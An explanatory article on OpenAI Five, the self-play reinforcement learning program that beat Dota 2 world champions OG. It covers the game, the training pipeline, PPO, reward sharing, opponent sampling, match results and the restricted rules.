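# OpenAI Five's Dota 2 results and the case for self-play as a route to powerful AI

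## What are Dota 2, reinforcement learning and self-play?

OpenAI Five was a computer program that played Dota 2, a team video game with a large professional scene. The AI company OpenAI developed it in 2018 and 2019 and trained it almost entirely by having it play against itself. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esport.

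The result drew interest well beyond gaming because of how the program learned. OpenAI gave it no human games to copy. It began by acting at random and improved over ten months, mostly by playing against copies of itself. Some OpenAI researchers, especially co-founder Ilya Sutskever, came to think that this kind of training could take AI a long way toward general intelligence.

### Dota 2

Valve Corporation released Dota 2 in 2013. The Register (2018) described it as "Command and Conquer meets Tolkien". Two teams of five play on a square map and defend bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a large structure called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. A typical game takes about 45 minutes.

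Before the game starts, each player picks one hero to control, a character with its own abilities. The full game offered 117 heroes at the time, of which OpenAI Five could play 17. Streams of weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, walk toward the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Players collect gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and they spend it on items that heal a hero or make it stronger. A hero who struggles against a single creep in the first minutes can often kill a crowd of them with one attack near the end.

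Much of the strategy is therefore about when to gather gold, which makes a team stronger but gives up ground, and when to group together to attack the enemy's defensive towers, which gains ground but leaves less time for earning gold. Players must make these choices with limited information, because a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. If three enemy heroes drop out of sight, they may be collecting gold somewhere harmless or on their way to an ambush.

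The best Dota 2 players are professionals. The 2019 world championship had a prize pool of over $35 million, the largest of any esport, and from 2013 to 2019 between half a million and a million people were playing the game at any given moment. A program that beats the top teams is therefore beating the best of a very large number of players.

AI researchers had already built programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. Berner and colleagues give figures for why Dota 2 looked harder:

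| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | about 80 | about 150 | about 20,000 |
| Values that describe what the player can observe | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |
| Actions available at a typical moment | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| Hidden from the player | nothing | nothing | everything out of the team's sight |

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so it chose about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game.

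The action counts exaggerate the gap somewhat. Each action in OpenAI's scheme combined a basic command, such as "move" or "attack", with choices of which of 189 units to target, which point on a nine-by-nine grid to aim at, and whether to wait zero, one, two or three frames. An order to move thus counts as 324 different actions (81 points times 4 delays), most of them nearly alike, and Berner and colleagues found that the program never learned to use the delay. The 20,000 decisions in Dota are also less important than 20,000 moves in Go would be. When OpenAI (2018) announced the five-player system, it noted that most individual actions in Dota have only a minor effect, while almost every move in Go is strategic.

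Long games make learning harder because it is difficult to tell which of some 20,000 small decisions deserve credit for a win. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere had generally believed that games this long would need fundamentally new algorithms. Looking ahead move by move, as chess programs traditionally do, was also unattractive because Dota's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and computing one step of the game takes milliseconds, compared with nanoseconds for chess or Go.

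### Learning from reward

OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the basic loop. The learner, or agent, observes its situation and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a single number that measures how good the outcome was. Training adjusts the agent so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The main difference from supervised learning, where every training example includes the correct output, is that no teacher gives the agent the right answer at each step.

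An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Berner and colleagues define it as a function from everything the agent has observed so far to a probability for each possible action. The agent then draws its next action according to those probabilities. Their policy was a neural network, in effect a very large formula with about 159 million adjustable numbers, and training changed only those numbers.

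The designers of a reinforcement learning agent have to decide what earns reward. The most direct choice in a game is a sparse reward, given only for the final result, a win or a loss. This matches the designers' goal exactly, but it comes only once per game, so the agent gets very little information about which of its actions helped. OpenAI Five trained with a common remedy, a shaped reward, which adds smaller amounts for intermediate results such as gold earned or towers destroyed.

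Dota 2 is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss, since only one team can win. Intermediate results such as gold are not zero-sum, because both teams can get rich at the same time. If gold earned reward without any correction, two copies of the same program might drift into leaving each other alone to collect it. OpenAI prevented this by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two teams' rewards always added up to zero. Most dealings between people, by contrast, are general-sum, meaning that the parties' interests partly conflict and partly agree. For example, two drivers merging into one lane both want to go first, but neither wants a crash.

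### Playing against a copy

In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. During OpenAI Five's training, copies of one network controlled the five heroes on its team, and the same network or an older version of it controlled the five heroes on the other team.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose a program keeps a table with one number for each position, an estimate of how well X will do from there. A finished game counts as 1 if X has won, 0 if X has lost and 0.5 for a draw. Every unfinished position starts at 0.5, as it does in course slides from UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The program plays both sides from this one table. As X it moves to the position with the highest number, as O to the one with the lowest, and now and then it moves at random to try something out. After each move it shifts the number for the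 old position a tenth of the way toward the number for the new one:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (value of next position − old estimate)

In an early game, X has two in a row with the third square open, O plays somewhere irrelevant, and X happens to complete the row. The estimate for the position just before the win rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The next time O faces that choice, the irrelevant move leads to a position worth 0.55 to X and the block leads to one worth 0.5, so O blocks. X can no longer win with a single open pair, but can still win from positions with two threats at once, because O cannot block both. The estimates for those positions therefore begin to rise. O then starts to avoid them too, and eventually most games are draws. The estimates typically settle after several thousand games, according to *Tic-Tac-Toe*, an online tutorial on this method.

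The program learned to block without being told to, because each improvement on one side turned an old habit on the other side into a losing one. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum, a sequence of challenges that gets harder by itself because the opponent improves with the learner. A table wouldn't work for Dota 2, which has far too many possible situations to list, so a neural network replaces it. The network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so what it learns in one situation can carry over to others like it.

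The same back-and-forth appeared in OpenAI's first Dota program, which played one-on-one. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that about three hours before a match with a top professional, the engineers tested the newest version and saw it lose a lot of health in the opening fight. They considered going back to an older version, then noticed that the bot was baiting its copies into attacking too eagerly by making itself look weak. With further self-play, the copies learned to counter the bait, and the odd opening disappeared.

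The obvious alternative to self-play is imitation learning, in which engineers collect records of human games and train a network to predict what the human did in each situation. OpenAI could have used this method. By August 2017 it had downloaded 5.8 million expert-level games, and it named imitation as a well-established place to start on the five-player version. But the system it announced ten months later used no human replays.

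In the 2017 post, OpenAI also argued that self-play was preferable because a supervised system can only be as good as its dataset, while in self-play the data improve as the agent does. The claim about supervised systems is too strong as a general law, because a network that learns from many players can average out some of their individual mistakes. But a library of human games does have a fixed size and standard, whereas self-play turns computing time into new games against an opponent of the learner's own strength. An agent trained on human games, however, starts with sensible habits and some experience of how people behave. A self-play agent has to find those habits by accident, and it may never have encountered a human trick if none of its copies happened to try it.

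### From backgammon to Dota

Self-play was an old idea by then. The best-known early success is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, which made its public debut at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon with a net loss of only 7 points over 38 games against top players. Its network chose the moves for both sides, starting at random, and early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Tesauro could compare self-play directly with imitation because his previous program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games using hand-designed features (measures of a position that experts consider important). The self-play network matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games when given only the raw board, and far surpassed it when given the same features. Professionals later changed a standard opening because of its analysis. The comparison favors self-play,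 but the strongest version still relied on human knowledge. Tesauro also suspected that backgammon suited self-play unusually well, because the dice force both sides into varied positions. In a game without chance, a self-taught player might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.

Google-owned DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game without dice. Early versions first trained on thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that started from random play and was given only the rules. It combined a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search made the network's play stronger, the network learned from the resulting games, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version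 of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Within two months DeepMind had a more general version, AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

OpenAI's Dota project ran alongside this work, and it did without search. Its main dates are these:

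- August 11, 2017: A bot for one-against-one Dota beats the professional player Dendi on stage at The International, the game's annual world championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) names a team of five as the next step.
- June 25, 2018: OpenAI presents OpenAI Five, which plays the team game under restricted rules and has started to beat amateur teams. Five days later the company begins the training run that will lead to the match with OG.
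- August 22–23, 2018: OpenAI Five loses both of its games at The International in Vancouver, one to the professional team paiN Gaming and one to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) puts its hopes in more training and in fixing bugs.
- April 13, 2019: OpenAI Five beats OG. Two days later OpenAI (2019) retires it as a competitor, apart from a last four-day trial against the public.

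In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI said it hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general", and that it would ultimately judge the project by its use on real-world tasks. In the final paper, Berner and colleagues offer a narrower hypothesis, that their methods can solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams if computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel. Few of the things people want from AI fit that description. Sutskever's case for self-play goes much further, which is why a retired video-game program is worth studying. The question is what we can infer from ten months of Dota training, and from the self-play results before and since, about how powerful AI will be trained.

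## How did OpenAI Five learn by playing against itself?

OpenAI Five learned from many thousands of Dota 2 games run at the same time, with copies of one neural network playing both sides. Some machines ran the games while others used the results to adjust the network, and the adjusted network was then used in the games. According to OpenAI, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota by the match with OG in April 2019.

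### One training cycle

Berner and colleagues describe the cycle roughly as follows:

1. Game machines run Dota 2 on ordinary processors at about half normal speed, because OpenAI found that it could then run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel. On every fourth frame, each game sends out a description of the situation for each hero.
2. A pool of graphics processors (GPUs) feeds these descriptions to the network and draws an action for each hero. The game doesn't wait for the answer. It runs on for four more frames in the meantime, so each action responds to the situation one step earlier.
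3. After 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, the game machine sends its data to the optimizers, a separate pool of GPUs that do the learning. The game then carries on.
4. Each optimizer picks random samples from its store of recent play and works out how to change the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The optimizers average their answers and all make the same change. At the project's largest scale, a single change drew on 2,949,120 time steps, or about four and a half days of Dota.
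5. After 32 changes, the optimizers publish a new version of the parameters. The GPUs that choose the actions download it and use it from then on, even in the middle of a game.

The network learned from a move one or two minutes after it was played. OpenAI found that this delay mattered more than it had expected. In an early design, the machines running the games sent data only after a game ended, so some of it arrived several hours old, after the optimizers had changed the network thousands of times. Updates based on such data were often useless or destructive because they reflected how well an older network's way of playing had worked, and the current network no longer played that way. In small test runs, a delay of about eight versions of the network, only a few minutes in a project of many months, slowed learning significantly.

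Reusing data also slowed learning. When the optimizers went over the same play two or three times, learning could take twice as long, and with eight passes the network might never become competent. OpenAI therefore used each piece of play about once on average and then discarded it. It also tried the strictest setup, in which the optimizers accepted only data from the current version of the network and used it at most once. The network learned about as much from each update but took nearly three times as long to reach the same rating, because machines sat idle while others finished their work.

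### One network for five heroes

The core of OpenAI Five's network was a long short-term memory layer, or LSTM, which carries a list of numbers from each moment to the next and revises it as it goes. A network without memory could respond only to what is visible now, which would be a serious handicap in Dota because an enemy hero who walked out of sight ten seconds ago is still a threat. The LSTM had 4,096 units and contained 84% of the network's roughly 159 million parameters.

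The layers before the LSTM condensed the observed values into one list of numbers. The layers after it produced a probability for each possible action and a single number called the value, an estimate of how much reward was still to come.

A separate copy of this network controlled each of the five heroes. All five copies had the same parameters, so any change from training applied to every hero. The copies behaved differently because each had its own memory and an extra input identifying its hero. Nearly all their other inputs were the same, since Dota teammates share what they can see.

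The five heroes' copies of the network could pass only a little information to one another. When OpenAI announced the system in June 2018, it wrote that the networks had no explicit channel for communication, but a diagram dated August 6 (OpenAI, 2018) shows a step in which the copies pool 512 of 2,048 numbers by taking the largest value in each position. According to Berner and colleagues, this step let each copy respond to the few inputs that only a teammate had, such as the terrain near that teammate and the teammate's previous action. Because the pooling came before the LSTM, no copy had access to another's memory or could send it a plan. The heroes' teamwork must have come mainly from shared information, identical parameters and the way OpenAI divided up the reward.

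### Dividing up the reward

OpenAI chose the weights of the shaped reward by hand. Two adjustments then determined how much of that reward each hero received.

The first was to subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which kept the rewards zero-sum. Suppose one hero on team A earns 10, its four teammates earn nothing, and each of the five heroes on team B earns 4. Team A's average is 2 and team B's is 4. After the subtraction, the hero who earned 10 has 6, each teammate has −4, and each hero on team B has 2, so the ten rewards add up to zero. If all ten heroes had earned 4, each would have ended up with 0.

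The second adjustment, which OpenAI called team spirit, decided how far teammates shared what they earned. If ρ is a hero's own reward and mean(ρ) is the average over its team, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ) × ρ + τ × mean(ρ)

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Take team A again, before the subtraction, with one hero earning 10 and four earning nothing. The average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the successful hero receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With τ = 0 the hero keeps all 10, and with τ = 1 everyone gets 2. The team's total is 10 in every case.

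Since a team wins or loses together, τ = 1 matches the real goal, but it makes learning harder at first. A hero wandering at random gets a reward of 2 because a teammate far away did something useful, and training then makes the wandering slightly more likely. These accidental rewards cancel out over enough games, but they add a lot of noise while the heroes are still learning to fight. OpenAI therefore started with a low τ and raised it, from 0.3 to 1 in the run that produced the version that beat OG.

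Small test runs support starting τ low. Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results. Random play scores 0, a simple hand-written bot scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. The heroes learned fastest with τ = 0 up to a rating of about 125, but a τ of 0.5 was ahead by 150 to 175. The researchers conjecture that full sharing is best for strong players, but the tests did not go far enough to show this. In June 2018, the Dota commentator Blitz said that playing the bots felt like facing "five selfless players", an effect that came largely from OpenAI raising τ.

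### How play changes the network

The optimizers had to learn from fragments of 34 seconds, most of which contained neither a win nor a loss. The value estimate made this possible. For each step, the optimizers compared what happened with what the network had predicted:

surprise = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the old situation

The tic-tac-toe program learned from the same difference, except that it had no rewards along the way and no γ, a factor slightly below 1 that makes rewards count for less the further off they are. If the network values a situation at 3.0, and the next step brings a reward of 0.1 and a situation worth 3.3, the surprise is about +0.4.

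An action may take a few moments to show its effect, so the optimizers credited it with later surprises too, at a declining rate:

advantage = surprise now + (γλ) × next surprise + (γλ)² × the one after + …

OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so a surprise 20 steps later, which is less than three seconds, counts for only about a third as much as an immediate one. Slower consequences have to influence learning through the value estimate. For example, if teams that abandon a certain tower usually go on to lose, the network learns to assign a low value to situations where the tower is undefended. Abandoning the tower then gets a negative advantage at once, long before the defeat. OpenAI also gradually raised γ. In the version it announced in June 2018, this increased the time it took for a future reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes.

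Training then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. Choosing how much to change the policy at each update is difficult because the data come from the old policy's play and become a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot. A single oversized update can ruin a good policy, which then produces bad data for the next update.

OpenAI's solution was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that some of its own researchers had recently developed. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define a ratio for each action in the data, the probability that the network gives the action now divided by the probability it gave when the action was taken. Training then adjusts the network to raise this quantity:

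average of min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

The clip function forces the ratio into a fixed range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range ran from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old network chose an action 10% of the time. The table shows what happens if that probability has risen to 15% or fallen to 5%, for an action that turned out well (advantage +2) and one that turned out badly (advantage −2).

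| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller of the two | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 15% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No gain from raising it further |
| +2 | 5% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Still pushes it up |
| −2 | 5% | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No gain from lowering it further |
| −2 | 15% | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Still pushes it down |

So PPO stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability beyond 12% and decreases in a bad action's probability below 8%. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, PPO applies the full correction. Probabilities can still leave this range because all actions depend on the same parameters, so an update that favors one action can also change the probability of another.

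Clipping made a large difference in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that random behavior got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without any limit on the size of updates, the average was −0.39, worse than random, though it was negative only because of a very bad result on one task. These were small problems compared with Dota. OpenAI considered quite different algorithms for the Dota project, including evolutionary ones, and chose PPO because it was the first to show any progress. PPO's clipped objective is still a standard point of reference, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from it and proposes a replacement for training language models.

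OpenAI's version of PPO also included a small bonus for varying its actions. Without the bonus, a network can start choosing the same mediocre actions almost every time and stop trying others. In early training, a moderate bonus worked best, and a much larger one made the heroes' play too erratic for the network to learn well.

### Choosing the opponents

The latest version of the network played against itself in 80% of the training games and against an older version in the other 20%. OpenAI included the older opponents to prevent what it called strategy collapse, in which an agent that trains only against its latest version loses the ability to handle varied opponents.

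Suppose an early version wins by sending all five heroes to attack at the start. Later versions learn to defend against this, and the attack disappears because it no longer works. The defense then stops helping the network win, so the skill can fade as training changes the parameters for other purposes. The network won't lose any games because of this until it meets a human team that attacks at the start. Training against only the newest version would be safe if beating it always meant beating its predecessors too. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on this assumption, which fails in games with cycles, like rock-paper-scissors.

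Berner and colleagues do not report a run without past opponents, so the Dota project itself doesn't show how much the 20% helped. The best direct evidence comes from an earlier OpenAI experiment. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to wrestle, some shaped like humans and some like four-legged ants. They varied how far back into training the opponents could come from, and then had the resulting wrestlers fight each other. These are the shares of bouts that each won, with draws making up part of the rest:

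| Opponents during training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version was worst for both the ant and the humanoid. The best alternative differed between the two. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained ant moving at random in a small ring is still something of an obstacle, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and gives its opponent nothing to learn from. Old opponents are therefore useful only if they can still challenge the current agent, and how many can depends on the game and the stage of training.

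OpenAI Five had a way of finding this out as it went along. Every past version i had a score, q, and OpenAI picked opponents with probability proportional to e^q:

p_i = e^(q_i) ÷ (sum of e^q over all past versions)

When the current network beat version i, that version's score went down:

q_i ← q_i − η / (N × p_i)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is a constant, which OpenAI set to 0.01. When the past version won, its score did not change. Every ten iterations, the current network joined the pool with a score equal to the highest in the pool.

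Dividing by p_i makes rarely used opponents lose more points per defeat, which offsets how seldom they play. In a pool of four versions with equal scores, each has p = 0.25, and a loss lowers its score by 0.01 / (4 × 0.25) = 0.01. If one score is about 1.85 below the other three, that version has p = 0.05, and a loss lowers its score by 0.01 / (4 × 0.05) = 0.05. The drop is five times as large, but the version plays only a fifth as often. If the current network always wins, the version's expected drop per game against the pool is 0.0025 in both cases (0.25 × 0.01 and 0.05 × 0.05). More generally, the expected drop is the current network's win rate against that version times η/N, so it depends on how easy the version is to beat and not on how often OpenAI picks it.

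Small differences in score build up over many games. Suppose two versions in the pool of four start with equal scores, and the current network beats the first every time and the second half the time. After 1,000 games against the pool, the first version's score will have fallen by about 2.5 and the second's by about 1.25. The second is then e^1.25, or roughly 3.5, times as likely as the first to be chosen as an opponent.

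The same rule works against forgetting. If the network can no longer beat some old version, that version's score stops falling while the others keep falling. The network then plays a larger share of its games against that version and has to relearn how to beat it. This can be slow if the old version's score had already fallen far below the rest. Berner and colleagues found that older versions soon dropped out of use when the network was improving quickly, and that later in training the network played against a much wider range of its past versions.

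Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, liken OpenAI's method to prioritized fictitious self-play, which DeepMind used in AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's method sets the chance of meeting each past version directly from the win rate against it. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes self-play as prone to overfitting to one opponent and forgetting how to beat earlier ones, and recommends training against a pool of past opponents, with the harder ones chosen more often.

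A pool of past versions can only preserve strategies that some earlier version used. All of OpenAI Five's past opponents came from a single line of training, so they were likely to share its blind spots. Bansal and colleagues had trained three wrestlers together from different random starting points, with each facing the others as well as itself. For the humanoid, the best wrestler from such a group did significantly better than the best of three trained separately, but training as a group made little difference for the ant.

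### What the heroes learned, and in what order

In June 2018, OpenAI described how the version it had at the time progressed during training. In the first games, the heroes walked around the map aimlessly. After several hours of training, they had begun to do things human beginners learn first, such as spreading out along the three main paths between the bases and killing creeps for gold. After several days, they consistently used basic human strategies. They tried to steal bounty runes, pickups that give gold, from the other team, and moved heroes around the map to gain an advantage on one path. Later they became good at coordinated attacks with all five heroes.

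OpenAI's bots learned some skills without a special reward for them. Good players walk in front of their own creeps at the start of a game to slow them down, so that the first fight takes place closer to their own tower. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach this to its one-on-one bot. Then a team member left a two-on-two version training while he was on vacation, to see how much it would improve, and it learned the trick without that reward.

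OpenAI Five's style changed during the training run that led to the OG match. Early on, its heroes preferred large group fights to collecting resources. It won in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, but if the other team avoided them and got far ahead, it couldn't recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights to gather resources when they were behind. One would expect self-play to encourage this change, because an all-out fighting style loses once copies of the same network learn to avoid fights. But Berner and colleagues caution that the style is hard to analyze rigorously, and that the hand-chosen rewards probably influenced it.

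The clearest example of one copy adapting to another is from 2017, when the one-on-one bot baited its copies by giving up health so that it seemed to be losing. The trick worked only as long as the copies attacked whenever their opponent seemed to be losing. Once they held back, the bot lost health without gaining anything, and training removed the trick as it would any other bad move.

Two days earlier, according to OpenAI, the professional player Pajkatt had baited the bot by luring it into a fight and then healing himself with a magic wand, an item that players don't usually buy so early. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. In training, its copies could buy only from a list of item sets that OpenAI had approved, and none of them included the wand that early, so no amount of self-play with that list would have prepared it.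 OpenAI added Pajkatt's item set to the list, and by Wednesday the bot was baiting its copies. The two events may be connected, though OpenAI does not say so.

The engineers could not wait for the copies to learn the counter, because the professional player Arteezy was due that afternoon. They had Monday's bot play the opening fight and the new bot play everything after it, and they finished combining the two 20 minutes before he arrived. The combined bot beat him ten games to none.

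## How well did OpenAI Five play, and could people find ways to beat it?

OpenAI Five lost four of its five games against professional opponents in August 2018, then won all twelve of its games against professional teams between October 2018 and April 2019. In four days of public play that April, it won more than 99% of its games, but one team beat it ten times.

### The matches

In May 2018, OpenAI Five was about as good as the best team of OpenAI employees, who ranked slightly below the middle of all Dota 2 players. The June 6 version won every game against them. It also beat a team of Valve employees and a group of much stronger audience members who had never played together. OpenAI then arranged informal games with an amateur team at the 93rd percentile and a semi-professional team at the 99th. OpenAI expected to lose badly, but the program won two of its first three games against each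 team.

Berner and colleagues list the major matches from June 2018 onward. Each score in the table gives OpenAI Five's wins first. "Drafted" means the two sides took turns choosing heroes before the game, as professionals do.

| Date | Opponent | Score | How the teams got their heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same five heroes on both sides |
| August 5, 2018 | Team of Dota commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Drafted twice; audience chose the program's heroes in the game it lost |
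| August 9, 2018 (private) | Team Secret | 1–2 | Drafted |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Set in advance |
| August 23, 2018 | Chinese stars | 0–1 | Set in advance |
| October 5, 2018 (private) | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Set in advance twice, drafted once |
| January 16, 2019 (private) | SG Esports | 4–0 | Set in advance once, drafted once, same heroes on both sides twice |
| February 1, 2019 (private) | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafted, with the draft reversed in one game |
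| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted |

The match on August 5 showed how much the result depended on each team's heroes. OpenAI had trained the network to estimate its own chance of winning, and could see that estimate once both teams had their heroes. According to OpenAI (2018), the estimate before the first game was 95%, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even, and the program won in under 22 minutes. It also won the second game. For the third, the audience deliberately gave it a bad combination of heroes. The estimate started at 2.9% and reached 17% at one point, but the program lost.

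Four days later, it beat Team Secret in 17 minutes and then lost two longer games. Secret may have learned something from the first game, though three games are too few to tell.

OpenAI Five played two games at The International, with line-ups chosen by a third party. One was against paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, which was already out of the tournament. The other was against Chinese players who had won an average of about $1 million each in their careers. OpenAI described both games as close. Against paiN, the program started badly, recovered some ground mid-game, then lost to a series of strategic pushes.

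All five losses in the table lasted more than 35 minutes, while 16 of the 19 wins lasted less than 32. This pattern is consistent with the trouble early versions had recovering once they fell behind, but it doesn't prove that the program was weak in long games, because stronger teams tend to win quickly anyway.

The two wins over OG are weak evidence by themselves, because a team exactly as good as OG would win two games in a row a quarter of the time. Irpan (2019) also noted in a blog post that OG, though still the reigning champions, was only about 11th in one ranking based on tournament results. The run of twelve wins is much harder to explain by luck, because a team evenly matched with its opponents would win twelve in a row about once in 4,000 attempts. However, ten of the twelve games were private, and all of them used OpenAI's restricted rules.

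OG had some success early in the first game. About five minutes in, OG killed three of the program's heroes in quick succession, and the program's estimate of its chances of winning dropped. At around 18 minutes, the program killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its own heroes in the middle of the map, and its estimate rose to 95%.

A player whose hero dies can pay gold to bring it back at once, which is called a buyback. Dotabuff (2019), a Dota statistics site, noticed that the program made unusual use of this in the match, buying back most of its heroes immediately from about level nine. Dotabuff wrote that when human players buy back immediately and then return to collecting gold, it usually suggests frustration. The tactic worked well for the program because it spread its gold evenly, so no single buyback cost too much, and because its heroes spent more time on the map gaining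 experience.

### A smaller version of the game

Every match used a reduced version of Dota 2, but OpenAI removed many of the restrictions as the project went on.

| | June 2018 | Early August 2018 | Late August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes available | 5 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Wards (items that reveal part of the map) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roshan (a powerful monster that both teams can fight for rewards) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
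| Invisibility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Couriers per team | 5, invulnerable | 5, invulnerable | 1, can die | 1, can die |
| Illusions and items that let a player control several units | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI Five had been playing with five invulnerable couriers, the units that carry items from the shop to the heroes. They constantly brought its heroes healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when a human player would normally have to retreat. OpenAI acknowledged that this had produced the program's high-pressure style, and that many observers felt they were not watching real Dota. It switched to a single courier only six days before it published its post reporting the losses at The International. It did not blame the change for those losses, but six days was a short time to adapt a style that had depended on the extra couriers.

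By April 2019, the main remaining restriction was that players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI had added two important items, the Bottle and the Divine Rapier, the previous autumn. The final rules excluded only one rune and three items, all of which let a player control several units at once.

There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes from 17, and about 167.5 million ways to choose five from 117, so the matches allowed fewer than one in 27,000 of the possible teams. Many of the missing teams would have been similar or useless, but the restriction still probably hurt the professionals more than the program. The professionals had spent years learning which of the 117 heroes work well together and which counter each other, and much of that knowledge was irrelevant in these matches. The program had trained on random teams drawn from the same 17 heroes.

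The small pool also let OpenAI draft by brute force. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two opposing teams from 17 heroes. OpenAI calculated the network's estimated chance of winning for each, then used a search program to pick the hero that left OG with the weakest replies. The estimate was 52.8% before OG's first choice in game one and 65.1% after it. A similar table for 117 heroes would need about 22 quadrillion entries, so OpenAI would have had to draft another way.

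After The International, OpenAI tried to add heroes, spending several weeks training with as many as 25. According to OpenAI, the program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but was not improving fast enough to reach a professional level before the OG match. In a smaller experiment by Berner and colleagues, though, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and they suggested that a full-size run might need about 20% more time. But that experiment covered only early training, while the slow progress with 25 heroes came at a much higher level of skill. OpenAI had not found out why progress was slow, so we can't tell from the program's results against professionals how it would have done in the full game.

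### Data and reaction time

Human players see only a small part of the map on screen at a time. They have to move the view to see what is happening elsewhere and click on units to check details such as their items. OpenAI Five received data directly from the game at every step, including the position and health of every unit its team could see, so it did not have to look around the map or estimate distances by eye.

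OpenAI chose this method partly because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed, and partly because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision. Berner and colleagues say that they took care to give the program only information available to human players, and that the remaining differences did not significantly bias the comparison. They don't report testing this, for example by letting the program see only one screen's worth of the map at a time.

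At least until August 18, 2018, the program also received some information that it should not have had. The paper's list of changes for that day includes the removal of "cheating" observations, which the paper does not explain. The matches against the commentators and Team Secret were before then, so those results call for some caution. The games at The International and all later matches came after the change.

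In other respects the program had less information than its human opponents. For a time, its data left out the areas covered by shrapnel, an attack that rains projectiles on part of the map, although human players could see these areas on the screen. The program's heroes learned to leave them when their health began to fall, but not to avoid entering them.

Reaction time was the other main complaint. In June 2018, OpenAI gave the program's average as 80 milliseconds. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, on the calculation. The program saw an event an average of 1.5 frames after it happened and could respond one frame later. At 33 milliseconds per frame, that is 2.5 × 33 = 82.5 milliseconds.

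OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds before the August matches. In the final system, an event could occur anywhere in a group of four frames, and the game then ran for another four while the network chose its response. The delay was therefore between five and eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and Berner and colleagues think players in the middle of a game probably take longer.

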